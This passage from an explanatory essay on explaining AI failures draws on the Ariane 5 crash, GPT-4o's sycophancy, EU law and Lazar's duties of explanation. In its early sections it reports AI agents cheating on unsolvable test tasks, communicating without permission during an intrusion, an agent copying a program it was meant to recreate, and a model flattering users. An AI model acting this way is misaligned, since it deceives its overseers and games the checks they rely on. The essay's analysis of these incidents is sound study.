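Some of the evidence does not depend on believing what the agents said. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This suggests that agents looked for another way to succeed when they could not do the task as intended. But agents probably also spent longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to join the discussion, so the figure cannot show whether agents discussed these tasks because they were stuck or because they had more time.

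The agents' written reasoning is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, such as Claude's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59. The agents wrote their reasoning before they acted, and Apollo's experiments with edited reasoning show that such text can affect what a model does next. The reasoning may still leave out some of what influenced the agents.

METR's method had weaknesses. There was too much text for people to read, so METR used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the analysis. Some of the agents in the intrusion ran on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators did not have time to check its labels in detail. They also could not question the model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR could not change the agents' circumstances to see whether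 they still joined in, whereas Lions' board could rerun the guidance program with the actual flight path.

Knowing an agent's motive also does not explain how the agent came to have it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. These questions were outside the scope of METR's own investigation.

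OpenAI examined old training records and reported that cheating had increased during the training that led to the main model. One agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI also believed that agents had learned to communicate without permission partly because it had trained them to cooperate through an approved tool. Both explanations are plausible, but like the explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, they concern the model's training and do not identify what in its weights now produces the behaviour.

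### Why repairing a model can change something else

After the failure, Ariane's engineers could switch off the alignment program at lift-off because they knew that nothing in flight needed it. A similar analysis before the first launch could have let them remove the program that destroyed the rocket. They seem to have kept it in case removing it had side effects.

When developers change a learned model's weights to fix one behaviour, they have no list of the other behaviours that depend on those weights. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update by replacing the whole model with an earlier one, and so lost the update's improvements, such as fresher data. As a more lasting remedy, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change both the training and the standing instructions the model receives. Developers can change the instructions without altering the weights, but training adjusts weights that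 many behaviours share.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) measured a side effect of this kind in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. They trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on conversations whose answers had a warmer tone but the same content. They asked the original and retrained models questions with known answers, on subjects such as medicine and general knowledge. The warmer models gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on average, and the gap grew to about 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

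The warmer models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem. The researchers also trained some of the models to be colder, and these were mostly as accurate as before. This suggests that the warmth caused the extra errors, rather than retraining in general. The warmer models became less accurate even though nobody had asked for this and the training conversations taught them no false facts. However, the experiment was not an attempt to repair a fault, and side effects can also be welcome.

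A mechanic who replaces a car part has to test that part and whatever connects to it, whereas developers who retrain a model should ideally test everything again, including behaviour that seems unrelated to the fault. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI planned more training against cheating and unauthorised actions, and expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. People can improve the monitoring without changing the model, but it can stop only what it detects.

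### Who owes an explanation

People can understand exactly how a machine failed and still find it hard to say who was responsible. Partners at several contractual levels jointly decided to leave the number in Ariane's software unprotected. The supplier of the guidance unit had followed its specification, which required the computer to shut down after an error. Lions blamed no individual and recommended a clearer division of authority. OpenAI, by contrast, could accept responsibility for releasing GPT-4o even though it could not fully explain the model's flattery. This supports Peters' view that developers can be answerable for a system without understanding its inner workings.

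Someone who has been harmed may also want an explanation. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that in some cases the whole community is entitled to one. Lazar (2022) defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. His argument runs roughly as follows:

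1. Companies and governments use computing systems to exercise power and often to govern, which means to settle, implement and enforce the rules by which an institution works.
2. Even if such power serves good ends, it is in tension with individual freedom, equality between citizens and a community's control over its own affairs.
3. It is therefore permissible only if the right people exercise it by proper procedures.
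4. When someone governs, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that this condition is met.
5. They can do so only if those in power can explain how they make decisions.

One of Lazar's examples is COMPAS, a program whose workings are secret and which estimates whether defendants will reoffend. It informs decisions about pretrial detention in the United States. Previously, no single person could influence such decisions across many jurisdictions except through the proper legal channels. The head of the company that makes COMPAS can now do so by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Each defendant may care mostly about the decision in their own case, but everyone in those jurisdictions has an interest in who sets the rule.

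Much depends on what step 5 requires. Lazar says a good explanation gives its audience a justified understanding, and that what counts as one depends on the audience's goals and abilities. Citizens who want to know whether a court may use COMPAS need to know who chose it, what it is meant to predict and how people can challenge it, but they don't need a list of weights. If they want to be sure it does not penalise people for where they live, they also need to know what affects its results. If the model is opaque, its makers may be unable to tell them, and openness about the institution would then meet only part of the duty.

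### What EU law asks for

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. Case C-203/22 at the EU's Court of Justice concerned an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month. The company had relied on an automatic credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and an Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided the required information.

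On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a way that let the woman understand which of her personal data it had used and how. Sending her a complicated formula or algorithm would not be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be suitable. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

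A firm does not need to understand its model to find out how different data would have changed a result. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who earns 1,800 euros a month and has lived at her address for four months. The firm runs it again with altered data and finds that she would have passed with an income of 2,100 euros, or with the same income and two years at her address. Both statements are true, and either may help her. But the firm could choose to tell her only about her income, and neither statement would reveal whether the model also counted her nationality against her. The Court also requires the firm to state the principles it actually applied, so one convenient example is probably not enough. The ruling does not settle how a firm should do so if nobody knows those principles.

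Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit, recruitment and public benefits. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of its role and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the rule in the Austrian case, this right also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. But the organisation that must explain the decision may have bought the model from another company and know even less about it than its makers do.

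People can count on the right in Article 86 only from 2 December 2027, although the article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until the later date for the kinds Article 86 covers. The article's own date may not have moved, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them have also been postponed.

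### Reasons for a system and reasons for a decision

A company that cannot explain a refusal may still have good reasons for using the model. The model may, for example, predict missed payments more accurately than the company's staff did. London's argument from medicine supports using a model for such reasons, but it is less clear that they justify any particular refusal.

Suppose a lender's model refuses 1,000 people, 900 of whom would have failed to repay. The lender can tell each person that the model is right about nine refusals in ten. This is a real reason, but it is the same for all 1,000, so it does not help the other 100 show that the model was wrong about them. If the lender instead cites an unpaid bill from last year, the applicant can check the claim and may be able to prove that she paid it.

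Sometimes people can reasonably ask only for reasons for using a system, not for each decision it produces. If a school has more suitable applicants than places and draws lots, the fairness of the draw is the only explanation it can give to a child who loses. Losing the draw implies nothing about the child, whereas a refusal of credit implies that the applicant is a poor risk, which may be false. A spam filter can also be wrong about an individual message, but the mistake does little harm and the user can retrieve the message.

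Juries are a harder case, since in many countries they convict people of serious crimes without giving reasons. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this practice, but required enough safeguards for the accused to understand the verdict, such as precise questions for the jury or clear directions from the judge. It found Richard Taxquet's trial unfair because the questions were too vague to show why the jury had convicted him. A jury can therefore convict without stating reasons only when the accused knows the case against him and can answer it.

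A lender with an opaque model could offer something similar. It could show applicants the data it used, let them correct mistakes, and send disputed cases to a reviewer who has the authority to overrule the model and can give reasons for the decision. These safeguards would catch a wrong address or an unpaid bill that belonged to someone else. They would help less if the data were correct but the model had applied a bad rule, because neither the applicant nor the reviewer could see the rule. The reviewer could still approve the loan after looking at the applicant's circumstances, but the model would keep applying the rule to everyone who did not complain.
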